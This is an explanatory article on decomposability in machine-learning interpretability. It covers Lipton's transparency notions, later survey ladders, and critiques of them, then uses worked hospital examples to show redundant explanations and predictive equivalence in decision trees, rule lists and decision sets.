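# Decomposability: understanding machine-learning models part by part, and where this stops working

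## What it means to understand a model one part at a time

A machine-learning model is decomposable when a person can explain each of its parts separately: every input, parameter and intermediate calculation. Decomposability is a concept in interpretability, the study of how far people can understand what a trained model does. People usually cite it when arguing for older, simpler models, such as decision trees and linear regression, over neural networks.

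A model, for this purpose, is a rule that turns some numbers into a prediction. Suppose that a hospital wants to estimate how many days a new patient will stay, and works with the formula

days = 1 + 0.05 × age + 0.02 × blood pressure.

The inputs are age and blood pressure, two columns in the hospital's table of past patients. The parameters are the numbers 1, 0.05 and 0.02. A learning algorithm adjusted them until the formula's output came as close as possible to the recorded stays, and they no longer change after this training. The calculations are two multiplications and a sum. For a patient of 60 with a pressure of 150, each product is 3, so the model predicts 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 days. Every part of this model has a plain meaning. For example, the 0.05 means that one more year of age adds a twentieth of a day to the prediction for any patient. Models in practical use can have thousands of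 inputs and billions of parameters, and much less of them may be understandable part by part.

### Three notions of transparency

The standard definition of decomposability comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), an essay that criticizes papers for calling their models interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from explanations produced after the fact, such as a map of the pixels that most affected a decision. He then divides transparency into three notions, according to whether a person looks at the whole model, its components or the algorithm that trained it.

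A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The hospital formula easily meets this standard. Lipton left "reasonable" undefined, arguing that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity could span only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide enough to include both ten steps and ten thousand. Decision trees reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with ten questions per prediction can contain 1,023 questions in total, so following one prediction takes a minute, but understanding the whole tree takes far longer. Lipton therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

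A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's examples are a decision-tree node that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" and a weight in a linear model that represents how strongly one input is associated with the outcome.

Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that a linear model's learning algorithm will reach a single best solution, even when trained on new data. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a proof is useful, but it doesn't explain what any particular weight means.

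A model can satisfy one of the three notions without satisfying the others. A linear model stops being simulatable when it has a very large number of inputs, and stops being decomposable when its inputs are heavily processed, but the proof about its training holds in both cases. Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could well be less transparent than a compact neural network.

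### Inputs that a person can read

Lipton's definition of decomposability requires each input to be interpretable on its own. This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous columns or elaborate combinations of measurements, even if the rest of the model is simple.

Two small decision trees show why a decomposable model needs inputs that people can interpret. Both classify images of handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, by applying three tests to each image. One tree first tests whether the figure is less than eight pixels wide, and later tests the number of corners in its outline. A person can explain why these tests are sensible, since a narrow figure is probably a 1 and a 4 has more corners than a 7. The other tree first tests whether pixel 407, in the fifteenth row and fifteenth column, is brighter than 90. Anyone can carry out this test, but it is hard to say why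 that pixel and that threshold should matter, or what the images that pass have in common. The two trees take equally long to work through by hand, but only the first is decomposable. The pixel tree may still be more accurate, because the measurements people have names for are not necessarily the ones that best separate the digits.

In medicine, raw data are often easier to understand than processed data. A nurse can interpret a heart rate straight from the monitor, but may not be able to interpret a ratio of two smoothed averages of it. Lipton used such a case to argue that linear models have no general advantage over neural networks. The case compared linear models with recurrent neural networks (networks that process a sequence step by step), which used nearly raw measurements from clinical records. The linear models came near the networks' accuracy only after researchers gave them heavily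 engineered inputs, which made them less decomposable.

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reached a similar view from building and explaining models for experts in other fields. In their experience, a model is only as interpretable as its features (inputs), and even a plain regression can be impossible to understand if the features are bad enough. They also thought "interpretable feature" was too broad a term, because experts who have to act on a prediction may need inputs with different properties. Their view comes from practice rather than an experiment, but it fits Lipton's condition well and adds that readability depends on the reader.

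### How the notions became levels

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) adopted Lipton's three terms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of some 400 publications. In their scheme, every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A person can think through the simplest models as a whole. More complicated models are too large for that, but a person can still understand each part. In the most complicated models, even the parts are beyond unaided understanding and require mathematical analysis.

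To make algorithmic transparency fit as the bottom rung, the survey had to shift the term's meaning from how a model is trained towards how it gets from input to output. The shift is incomplete, since the survey's example, the error surface of a linear model, still concerns training. Another survey, *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), kept the term for training, as Lipton had. On the ladder, a model is algorithmically transparent if its procedure can be analysed mathematically, whether or not its parts mean anything to a reader.

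The survey then placed each family of models on the rungs in a large table, which *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) restated in fewer words. The three rows that matter most here cover decision trees, additive models and Bayesian networks. An additive model adds up one curve per input and sometimes a few terms for inputs acting together. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that show how each variable depends on its neighbours. The rows below are condensed from both versions.

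| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A person can work out the prediction alone, with no mathematical background | The rules leave the data unaltered and remain readable | A person can understand the prediction process by going through the tree |
| Additive model | The inputs, the curves and any interactions stay within human grasp | The interactions are too complex to simulate, so the reader has to take the model apart | The inputs and interactions are too complex to analyse without mathematical tools |
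| Bayesian network | The intended audience directly understands the variables and the relations between them | The relations involve so many variables that the reader has to break them down into marginals | The relations resist interpretation even when broken down, and only mathematical tools help |

A marginal is the probability distribution of one variable after summing over all the others. For example, the marginal for pneumonia gives the overall chance that a patient has it, whatever their symptoms and other diseases.

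The rows for additive models and Bayesian networks describe a decline from left to right, but each cell in the row for trees names something good about them. For trees, the decline appears only in the survey's prose, where a simulatable tree is "somewhat small", a larger one is decomposable, and one that is larger still and combines its inputs in complicated ways is only algorithmically transparent. The table also does not fully fit the survey's definition of decomposability, which requires that a person be able to understand every part without additional tools. Yet the table counts an additive model as decomposable when it requires "decomposition techniques", and a Bayesian network when someone has to compute marginals first. A marginal is a result that depends on many of the network's parts at once, and computing it can take a good deal of calculation. So the middle column covers both models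 whose parts are readable as they stand and models from which a person has to produce readable pieces by further work.

The nesting is also a stipulation rather than a finding about models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require the inputs of a simulatable tree to be easy to understand as well as few, so simulatable models are decomposable by definition. They can therefore exclude the pixel tree, which a person can simulate in seconds without being able to explain its inputs. Lipton's notions carry no such requirement, and he did not nest them. His scheme also allows for a very small neural network that a person can run by hand even if no theorem guarantees where its training will end. In the survey's table, networks with several layers get a cross in all three columns whatever their size, and so do ensembles of trees, although a single artificial neuron counts as simulatable.

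The survey does not specify how many nodes make a tree too large to simulate, or how many variables force a reader to resort to marginals. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide to using AI systems responsibly, also gives no figure, asking only that the number of features and interactions be "low enough" for a clear understanding of what each part does. Belle and Papantonis acknowledged that their own tables, made without experimental comparisons, give only an intuitive picture of what the models allow.

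Without thresholds to apply, researchers can sort the same models quite differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method one primary kind of transparency according to its family. It classed trees under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar past cases, under algorithmic transparency. The study limited its ordinary trees to a depth of six questions, but a tree of that depth can still have 64 endpoints. It would be classed as simulatable, while a linear formula with only two inputs would be placed one class lower. These labels do no harm when comparing accuracy, which was the study's purpose, but they don't show whether a particular model is readable. Billa and colleagues did not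 try to measure readability, since no generally accepted measure exists.

### Are simple models easy to understand?

The ladder rests on the assumption that readability is a single quantity, which models have more or less of. In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher of science Räz (2024) tested this assumption on models commonly called interpretable. He considered only the function that a trained model computes, and asked what allows a person to grasp it, for instance to predict how the output will change when an input does.

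Linear models and decision trees have to be understood in different ways. Someone who knows how the linear hospital formula responds to one more year of age for one patient knows how it responds for every patient, and can build an understanding of the whole model from there. In a tree, knowing what happens to one group of patients gives no information about any other group. A person has to start with how the questions divide up all possible cases, and only then look at the prediction for each group. Both models are simple, the linear model in the form of its function and the tree in the form of its partition. The only functions Räz found in both families are those that give the same output for everyone.

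Räz drew four dimensions from these and two more general kinds of model: how many inputs there are, how large the model is, how sharply the response to a single input can bend, and how many inputs interact and in how complicated a way. These do not combine into one score. For example, a small tree can use four or five inputs in one prediction and remain readable, because its interactions are only a chain of yes-or-no answers. Interpretability therefore can't be limited to models with interactions between at most two inputs, even though a person can still plot those. A threshold for "interpretable" would need a single scale and a principled cutoff, and Räz doubted that either exists. It is better to say that a tree becomes less interpretable as it grows than to look for the size at which it stops being interpretable.

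If that is right, the rungs of the ladder are at best rough groupings, and two models on the same rung may be readable in quite different respects. The word "decomposable" still has a use. Räz insisted that for any given family of models, one can state clearly what a person understands and how.

### Weak links between parts

People hoped to understand complicated things through their parts long before machine learning, and Herbert Simon gave this hope a classic formulation in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system complex, roughly, if it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. The whole is then more than the sum of the parts in a practical sense, because inferring what the system will do is not trivial even with full knowledge of the parts and the laws by which they interact.

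Simon argued that many such systems are manageable because their interactions are unevenly distributed. A thin gas is decomposable because its molecules hardly affect one another, so a physicist can treat each as if it were alone. A system is nearly decomposable if the links between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. In the illustrative figures, heat flows between neighbouring cubicles in a room at a rate of 100, and through the wall of a room at a rate of 1 or 2. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after a few hours, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently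 of the others in the short run, and is affected only by their overall temperatures in the long run. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe what happens.

Simon admitted that such systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones, but held that they are common in nature. He added that the world may look decomposable partly because people largely fail to notice or understand any important systems that lack this structure. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, found even near-decomposability "a little optimistic". Cilliers argued that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so nobody can predict their effects in any general way, and that they can matter even when they are few or weak.

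Lipton's condition is that each part has a meaning, whereas Simon's is that the parts interact only weakly, and a system can meet either condition without the other. An additive model without interaction terms corresponds to the thin gas, since each input makes its contribution regardless of the others. Räz calls this additivity a weak form of decomposability, and the model would have it even if nobody knew what the inputs stood for. Conversely, a person may be able to explain every node and arrow in a diagram without knowing what they do together. The comparison with Simon's systems has limits, because his results concern behaviour over time and a formula for hospital stays has no short or long run. Simon also argued that natural systems should tend to be nearly decomposable because they evolve much faster from stable subassemblies. It is not obvious that anything similar holds for a model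 whose parameters an algorithm has tuned together to reduce error.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) requires both conditions and sets a considerably stricter standard than Lipton's. An interpretation must consist of parts that can be described individually and whose composition equals the whole. It must also approximate the model's internal computation, not just reproduce its outputs, and be short enough for a human to read.

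### Five ways in which reading by parts can fail

A model can have too many parts to understand one at a time. A linear model with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 weights, and nobody will read them all, even though each is as easy to explain as the weight on age in the hospital formula. Readers have limited time and memory, so understanding gets harder gradually as parts are added, and experiments can measure roughly at what point readers start to struggle.

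Some parts of a model can be unreadable, such as pixel 407 of an image or a column that a bank has renamed "V17" to protect its customers. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes an interpretation as a partial mapping from a model's variables and processes to concepts that people understand. The mapping is partial because some parts may not correspond to any concept. Rule-based models come with such a mapping, but the internal components of neural networks typically do not. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* lists neurons, layers and blocks as the components through which to understand a network, but a person can identify a layer without being able to explain it.

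The meaning of a part can depend on other parts. In the hospital formula, 0.05 is the effect of a year of age among patients with the same blood pressure. If the hospital adds the number of chronic illnesses as an input and retrains the model, the weight on age will probably shrink, because older patients have more illnesses. Lipton gives the example of an association between vaccination and flu risk that can change sign depending on the other inputs chosen. Räz replied that this makes it harder to learn about the world from a model, but no harder to grasp the function itself. The reply seems right for a fixed linear formula, but it does not help once inputs interact. If a year of age counts double for smokers, no single number describes the effect of age, even within the model.

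Different weights can also produce the same predictions. Suppose the hospital's table records blood pressure twice, in millimetres of mercury and in kilopascals, so that 150 in one column is always 20 in the other. The model can put a weight of 0.02 on the first column and none on the second, or none on the first and 0.15 on the second. It can also put 0.04 on the first and −0.15 on the second, so that high pressure seems to lengthen the stay in one unit and shorten it in the other. All three versions add three days for this patient and agree on every other patient, but reading their weights one by one gives three different explanations of the same predictions.

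Finally, the behaviour of a whole model can be hard to understand even when every part is readable. This problem is separate from having too many parts. To find the longest stay a linear model can predict, one only has to set each input with a positive weight to its highest value and each input with a negative weight to its lowest, which is feasible by hand even for 10,000 inputs. A vote among a few hundred small trees offers no obvious shortcut of this kind, though each tree may be easy to read. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the divide-and-conquer strategy of explainable AI in general does not show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this understanding. Someone could read every tree in the hospital's model and still not know whether it ever predicts a shorter stay for a patient merely because that patient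 is older.

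## Decision trees and rules

A decision tree sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same prediction. To use one, a person starts at the root, the node at the top, applies the test there and follows the branch that matches the result to the next node. They repeat this until they reach a leaf, which holds a prediction. In ordinary trees each test uses a single input, such as a patient's age in a test of whether the patient is over 65. A path is the sequence of tests and results from the root to one leaf.

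A person can read a node as a test or as a group of cases. The test compares one value with a threshold, and nothing else in the tree affects what that comparison means. The group, however, depends on the nodes above it. Lipton's example of a node, "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", describes the whole group only if the node sits directly below the root. Further down, the same test might pick out patients with high pressure who are also over 65 and do not smoke, and a reader has to collect these conditions along the path. A reader can therefore understand each test separately, provided that the inputs are understandable, but needs the whole path to make sense of the prediction in a leaf.

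### Total size and path length

A binary decision tree with ten tests on every path has 1,024 leaves. An eleventh level would add one test to each prediction and double the number of leaves. A lopsided tree of depth 10, with a leaf on at least one side of every test, has only 11 leaves.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) includes trees of both shapes, trained on public datasets. A tree for recognising letters of the alphabet has 64 leaves and is full, so every prediction takes 6 tests. A tree for classifying DNA sequences has 89 leaves and is completely lopsided, so some sequences reach a leaf after one test and others only after 88. The second tree contains only 25 more tests than the first (88 compared with 63), but its longest path is almost fifteen times as long.

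Which of the two quantities matters depends on the reader's question. One path is enough to find the prediction for one patient, but a reader has to check every leaf to find out which patients get the longest predicted stay.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) measured how much such properties affect people who use a tree. In their survey, 69 respondents, including data-mining experts and novices, answered 98 questions. The main tasks were to classify a case, explain a classification, validate a statement and discover something new from the tree. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and between two and four branches per node. The researchers recorded how long each answer took, whether it was correct and how difficult the respondent found the question. Because people differed widely in speed, every respondent answered all the questions,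 and the researchers compared each person's results on different trees.

In their survey, Piltaver and colleagues also varied what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf that a person has to reach to answer a question. It ranged from 1 to 7 and was the most important of the properties they studied, ahead of the number of leaves, the branching and the depth of the whole tree. This supports Lipton's suggestion to separate a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction. Piltaver and colleagues proposed replacing a plain count of leaves with two measures of comprehensibility, a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves and a weighted sum of the branching along the paths.

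The result holds for small trees. A person can take in 11 leaves at a glance, but the number of leaves could matter much more when there are hundreds. Question depth also does not distinguish a question about one deep leaf from one that requires comparing all the leaves, although the second takes far more work in a large tree.

### Following a path without understanding it

People can follow a path through a decision tree correctly without knowing why its tests matter, as with the tree that tests pixel 407. A user study in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) gave people a task of this kind. *ReShap* trained decision trees to imitate the moves of neural networks that had learned to play video games. For the maze game MsPacman, the tree's inputs were 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen image, rather than ghosts or pellets. Fifty people were shown the tree and situations from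 the game, and had to work out which move the tree would choose. Each person did this four times, and the study recorded their accuracy, their response time and how much they trusted the tree on a five-point scale.

One path in the tree has three tests. Feature 13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0.00, below 1.97, and feature 11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so the reader goes left twice and arrives at move 7. The path does not explain why move 7 is sensible, because nobody has established what feature 13 responds to.

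A high score on this task would therefore show that people can simulate the tree's individual predictions, but not that the tree is decomposable. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility, but they list giving the features a meaning as future work. The participants worked with only one kind of model, so the study can't show whether another kind would have been easier to follow.

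In the same paper, the inputs to a spacecraft-landing game include speed, angle and contact with the ground, so a person can read the tests in the game's trees directly. The tree imitating one of the networks chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations but earned only 45.6% of its score, so reading that tree explains the tree's own behaviour but only part of the network's.

### Sufficient reasons

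A path correctly explains a prediction in the sense that any case with the same results on its tests ends in the same leaf. The path can still contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction.

Suppose a hospital alerts a doctor if a patient has a fever or low oxygen. A decision tree for this rule can test for fever first. Patients with a fever go to a leaf that predicts an alert, and the others go on to the oxygen test. Another tree can start with oxygen and test for fever only if the oxygen level is normal. Both trees have two tests and three leaves, and they make the same prediction for every patient.

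| Patient (x1, x2) | Prediction | Path in the fever-first tree | Path in the oxygen-first tree | What is enough for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | x2 = 0, x1 = 0 | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 together |
| (0, 1) | 1 | x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | x1 = 1 | x2 = 0, x1 = 1 | x1 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | x1 = 1 | x2 = 1 | x1 = 1, or x2 = 1 |

Low oxygen is enough for the hospital to alert the doctor, whether or not the patient has a fever. But in the fever-first tree, the path for the patient (0, 1), who has low oxygen but no fever, contains two conditions: no fever and low oxygen. Someone who reads this path as an explanation will wrongly conclude that the alert depended partly on the patient having no fever.

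The last column lists sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the prediction whatever the other inputs are. Formally, let f be the model and v a case with the prediction f(v) = c. A set S of inputs is a sufficient reason if f(x) = c for every case x that has the same values as v on all the inputs in S. It is minimal if no input can be removed from S without losing this property. The inputs tested on a path always form a sufficient reason, but it may not be minimal. If it is not, the path is called redundant.

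A minimal sufficient reason need not be the smallest one, because a case can have one with two inputs and another with three, if neither contains the other. A case can also have a minimal sufficient reason that does not appear on its path through the tree. The patient (1, 1) has both a fever and low oxygen, and either is enough to determine the prediction, but the path in each tree includes only the one tested first.

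A path can be redundant even when every node in the tree is necessary. In the fever-first tree, the fever test is irrelevant to the prediction for one of the groups that pass through it, but without the test the tree could not handle patients who have a fever and normal oxygen.

### Why redundant paths are hard to avoid

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that, for some functions, no learning algorithm can avoid redundant paths by finding a smaller tree. Their proof extends the hospital example from two inputs to any number m, with the prediction 1 if at least one input is 1.

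Suppose a tree checks whether any of m inputs is 1, testing them in any order. If the first input tested is 1, the prediction is settled and the branch ends in a leaf. If it is 0, the tree must still check the other m − 1 inputs, which is the same problem with one input fewer. This repeats until one input is left, so the tree has a path with m tests on which the first m − 1 inputs are 0 and the last is 1. The last condition alone is a sufficient reason for the prediction. With 20 warning signs, for example, some patient gets a path of 20 conditions, 19 of which are irrelevant. The order of the tests only affects which patient this is.

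Some functions don't have this problem. If the hospital alerted the doctor when a patient had exactly one of the two symptoms, every path would need both of its conditions, because changing either symptom would change the prediction. Izza and colleagues showed that a tree has no redundant path only if the conditions on each path form a minimal sufficient reason, and argued that such functions are very unlikely to occur in practice.

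Even small published trees can have paths with unnecessary conditions. In a tree for deciding whether to play tennis, one path includes the conditions "high humidity" and "overcast", although the tree predicts play on every overcast day. Another tree predicts whether a person will commit a further offence. It predicts yes for everyone aged 25 or under with exactly two earlier offences, but the path also tests their juvenile record, so a defendant who read it could easily conclude that this record had affected the prediction. In a tree for noughts and crosses, produced by an algorithm that specifically looks for optimal small trees, one path tests five squares when two are enough.

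### How common redundant paths are

A computer can easily remove the irrelevant conditions from a path. It goes through the inputs on the path one at a time, lets each take any value, and checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different prediction. If they do, it drops the conditions on that input.

One decision tree for "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" predicts 1 on the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1. Each of its four paths to the prediction 0 requires x3 = 0 or x4 = 0. The conditions x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 rule out all four, so the explanation can leave out x1 and x2. Finding a minimal sufficient reason like this one, from which no further condition can be dropped, takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder, and nobody knows a fast general method for it.

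In 2020 experiments, Izza and colleagues applied this procedure to trees trained on 80 public datasets with two learning programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited it to six tests per path. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) had no such limit but pruned its trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant, though the percentages varied widely between datasets.

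| Dataset | Program | Longest path | Leaves | Redundant paths | Irrelevant inputs on those paths (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans | ITI | 6 | 8 | 87% | 65% |
| Car ratings | IAI | 6 | 22 | 86% | 45% |
| Spam email | ITI | 15 | 72 | 76% | 25% |
| Census incomes | IAI | 6 | 42 | 33% | 25% |
| Census incomes | ITI | 17 | 255 | 75% | 22% |
| Letters of the alphabet | ITI | 46 | 2,429 | 6% | 9% |

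The tree for heart scans has only 8 leaves, yet 7 of its 8 paths contain irrelevant conditions, while almost all the paths in the enormous tree for letters are free of them. The paths in a small tree can therefore still be poor explanations, although the census trees suggest that for a given dataset a deeper tree is often worse. The 2022 paper also examined 24 trees printed as examples in textbooks and surveys, and found at least one redundant path in each.

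In a very deep tree for thyroid disease, Izza and colleagues reduced a path of 40 tests to sufficient reasons of 5 or 6 inputs each. These figures somewhat overstate the reduction, because deep trees often test the same input several times, while a sufficient reason includes each input only once.

Each percentage is a share of paths, so a path that one patient in a thousand takes counts as much as a path that half of them take. The researchers also calculated the share of all possible cases that follow a redundant path, which was 20.1% for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. But this measure gives every combination of input values the same weight, including combinations that never occur. The definition of a sufficient reason also includes those combinations, which makes the results conservative. If the program could ignore them, it would have fewer cases to rule out and might find more conditions to drop,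 but never fewer.

From these results, Izza and colleagues concluded that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretability means giving short explanations. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. A redundant path is still true, and a reader can still check every test on it, but the reader can't tell from the path alone which tests mattered. This is a defect when someone wants to know why they got a particular decision, but a program can fix it in a fraction of a second per tree, whereas training an IAI tree took 70 seconds on average.

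### Different trees with the same predictions

The fever-first and oxygen-first trees are predictively equivalent, meaning that they give the same prediction for every possible case. Like the hospital formula with blood pressure in two units, they show non-identifiability, meaning that different settings of a model's parts fit the data equally well. No amount of data could favour one tree over the other, so a learning algorithm picks between them for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the order in which it searches.

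In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens. They used a program to list every tree with at most three tests per path whose score on the training data was close to the best possible. The score combines errors with a small penalty for each leaf. Some equivalent trees were trivial duplicates, because the last test on a path led to the same prediction either way. The researchers removed these first, then the remaining duplicates. The counts below are averages over five splits of each dataset.

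| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without trivial duplicates | Trees that differ in some prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest within two years | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Accepting a shop coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast tumours | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

For the coupon data, only one tree in twelve was a distinct model. Even without the trivial duplicates, 40% to 60% of the remaining trees made the same predictions as another tree.

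To detect the duplicates, McTavish and colleagues translated each tree into a logical formula that has no order of tests. Every path to the prediction 1 becomes a group of conditions joined by "and", and the groups are joined by "or". The fever-first tree gives "x1, or (not x1 and x2)", and the oxygen-first tree gives "x2, or (not x2 and x1)". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas, reduces both to "x1 or x2". They did the same for the prediction 0 and then compared the results.

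The formula is also more useful than the tree when information is missing. If nobody has taken a patient's temperature, the fever-first tree cannot get past its root, even if the patient's low oxygen already guarantees an alert. McTavish and colleagues deleted half of all input values at random from four datasets. The formulas gave a definite prediction for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the paths did, and each of these predictions matched the tree's prediction with complete data.

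### A correction and a faster test

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, pointed out two weaknesses in this method. One is that it can fail to recognize equivalent trees. A formula can have several shortest versions, and they give an example with four inputs that has two. If the simplification produces different versions for two equivalent trees, the comparison will miss that they are equivalent. McTavish and colleagues had guarded against this by requiring that the program sort its intermediate results and always make the same choices, and their proof is valid under these conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that common programming languages do not formally guarantee that a program will always make the same choices. Even if this error occurred, the method would never declare two different models equivalent. The counts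 in the table could thus include some undetected duplicates, but the finding that duplicates are common would stand.

The more serious weakness is speed. The simplification begins by listing all the minimal sufficient reasons, and a tree can have far more of these than it has nodes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed trees in which the prediction for a certain case is guaranteed to stay the same as long as one particular input and at least one input from each of r pairs keep their values. Each pair offers two choices, so the case has 2^r minimal sufficient reasons, while the tree has only 6r + 3 nodes. With r = 6, a standard implementation took about 46 minutes. With r = 7, for a tree of 45 nodes, the researchers stopped it after more than 41 hours.

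Their alternative compares the two trees path by path. It pairs each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different prediction, and checks whether the two paths require different values of the same input. If every pair does, the trees are equivalent. If some pair does not, a case can follow both paths, and the trees disagree about it. The hospital's trees have four such pairs. For instance, the fever-first path "x1 = 1" leads to an alert and the oxygen-first path "x2 = 0, x1 = 0" does not, but they require different values of x1. The other three pairs also require different values of x1 or x2, so the trees are equivalent.

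This test took 3.7 seconds for a pair of trees with 1,203 nodes each, and just under eight minutes for a pair with 6,003 nodes each. The older method's slow cases are artificial, and it worked on the shallow trees McTavish and colleagues used it for. But there is now no reason to compute the formula just to check whether two large trees are the same model.

With r = 200 in this construction, every node in the tree is a yes-or-no test, and a computer can find one minimal sufficient reason for a prediction in under two seconds. But a complete list of these reasons would have at least 2^200 entries, too many to write down.

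### What a node's position means

The hospital's two trees are the same model, but one has fever at the root and the other has oxygen. So people can't safely assume, as they often do, that the test at the root is the most important one.

Numerical importance scores can have the same problem. Gini importance, a common score, measures how much an input's tests reduce the mixture of outcomes in a group. If a share p of a group has outcome 1, its impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an even mixture. If the four kinds of patient in the hospital example are equally common, three quarters of patients trigger an alert, and the impurity at the root is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. In the fever-first tree, the fever test splits the patients into two halves with impurities of 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, a reduction of 0.125. The oxygen test then removes the remaining 0.25,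 so oxygen appears twice as important as fever. In the oxygen-first tree, fever appears twice as important as oxygen, so in both trees the input at the root gets the lower score.

McTavish and colleagues demonstrated this reversal for the function "x1 and x2", and found a more extreme case with twelve inputs, ten of which determined the outcome. The same inputs had very different scores in three equivalent trees, and some inputs that mattered scored barely higher than the two that did not. Scores that use only the model's predictions avoid the problem. For example, permutation importance measures how much shuffling one input's values reduces accuracy, so it is the same for all equivalent trees.

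Sufficient reasons also don't depend on the layout. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that equivalent trees have the same sufficient reasons, because the definition refers only to predictions. This makes them a better basis than a node's position for explaining a prediction. Position still matters when people follow the tree as a procedure. For example, placing an expensive blood test low in the tree means that fewer patients need it. Even then, the tree's order may not be the cheapest. McTavish and colleagues trained a program to choose which input to obtain next, and it lowered the average cost of reaching the same predictions on all four datasets.

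### Rule lists and decision sets

Any tree can be rewritten as a set of rules, one for each path. The fever-first tree becomes three rules: "if fever, alert", "if no fever and low oxygen, alert" and "if no fever and normal oxygen, no alert". Every patient follows exactly one path and so satisfies exactly one rule. The irrelevant condition, "no fever", is in the second rule only to keep it from overlapping with the first. If the hospital drops the condition, a patient with both symptoms satisfies two rules, which is harmless because both call for an alert.

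There are two common ways to write rules without forcing them apart. A rule list has a fixed order, and each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. A clinic might use this one:

1. If the patient is under 18, refer to the children's clinic.
2. Otherwise, if systolic blood pressure is over 180, treat as urgent.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has a fever, give an appointment today.
4. Otherwise, give a routine appointment.

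Each rule is short, but its meaning depends on the rules before it. Rule 3 gives an appointment today only to patients with a fever who are at least 18 and have a blood pressure of 180 or less. To understand a rule in isolation, a reader has to add the opposite of every earlier condition, so the twentieth rule has nineteen hidden conditions. Moving a rule can change what it does, even if its wording stays the same.

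The rules in a decision set have no order, and each states all its conditions and holds regardless of the others, so a reader can start with any of them. In a decision set, the clinic's third rule would become "if the patient is at least 18, has a blood pressure of 180 or less and has a fever, give an appointment today", which is longer but complete. In Lipton's terms, such a rule comes closer than a rule in a list to having a meaning of its own. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec proposed a method for learning decision sets from data in *Interpretable Decision Sets* (2016).

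For some functions, the decision set is also far shorter than the tree. The function "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" needs two rules with two conditions each, and a default of 0. Its tree has seven leaves, because it has to test x3 and x4 in two places. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the set has ten rules and a tree built the same way has 2,047 leaves. Izza and colleagues note that rule lists, too, can express some functions much more briefly than trees can. They conjecture that lists also have redundant explanations, and the hidden conditions in the clinic's list fit this conjecture.

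Rules in a decision set are independent only if overlapping rules agree. The simplified formulas of McTavish and colleagues meet this condition because they come from a tree that gives one prediction per case. Rules learned directly from data may conflict. If one rule gives patients with a fever an appointment today and another refers everyone under 18 to the children's clinic, a child with a fever satisfies both. The clinic could rank the rules, but this brings back the order that the set was meant to avoid. It could also let all the matching rules vote, but then the outcome of any one rule depends on how many others apply, as it does in a vote among many trees.

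## Linear and additive models: one weight or curve for each input

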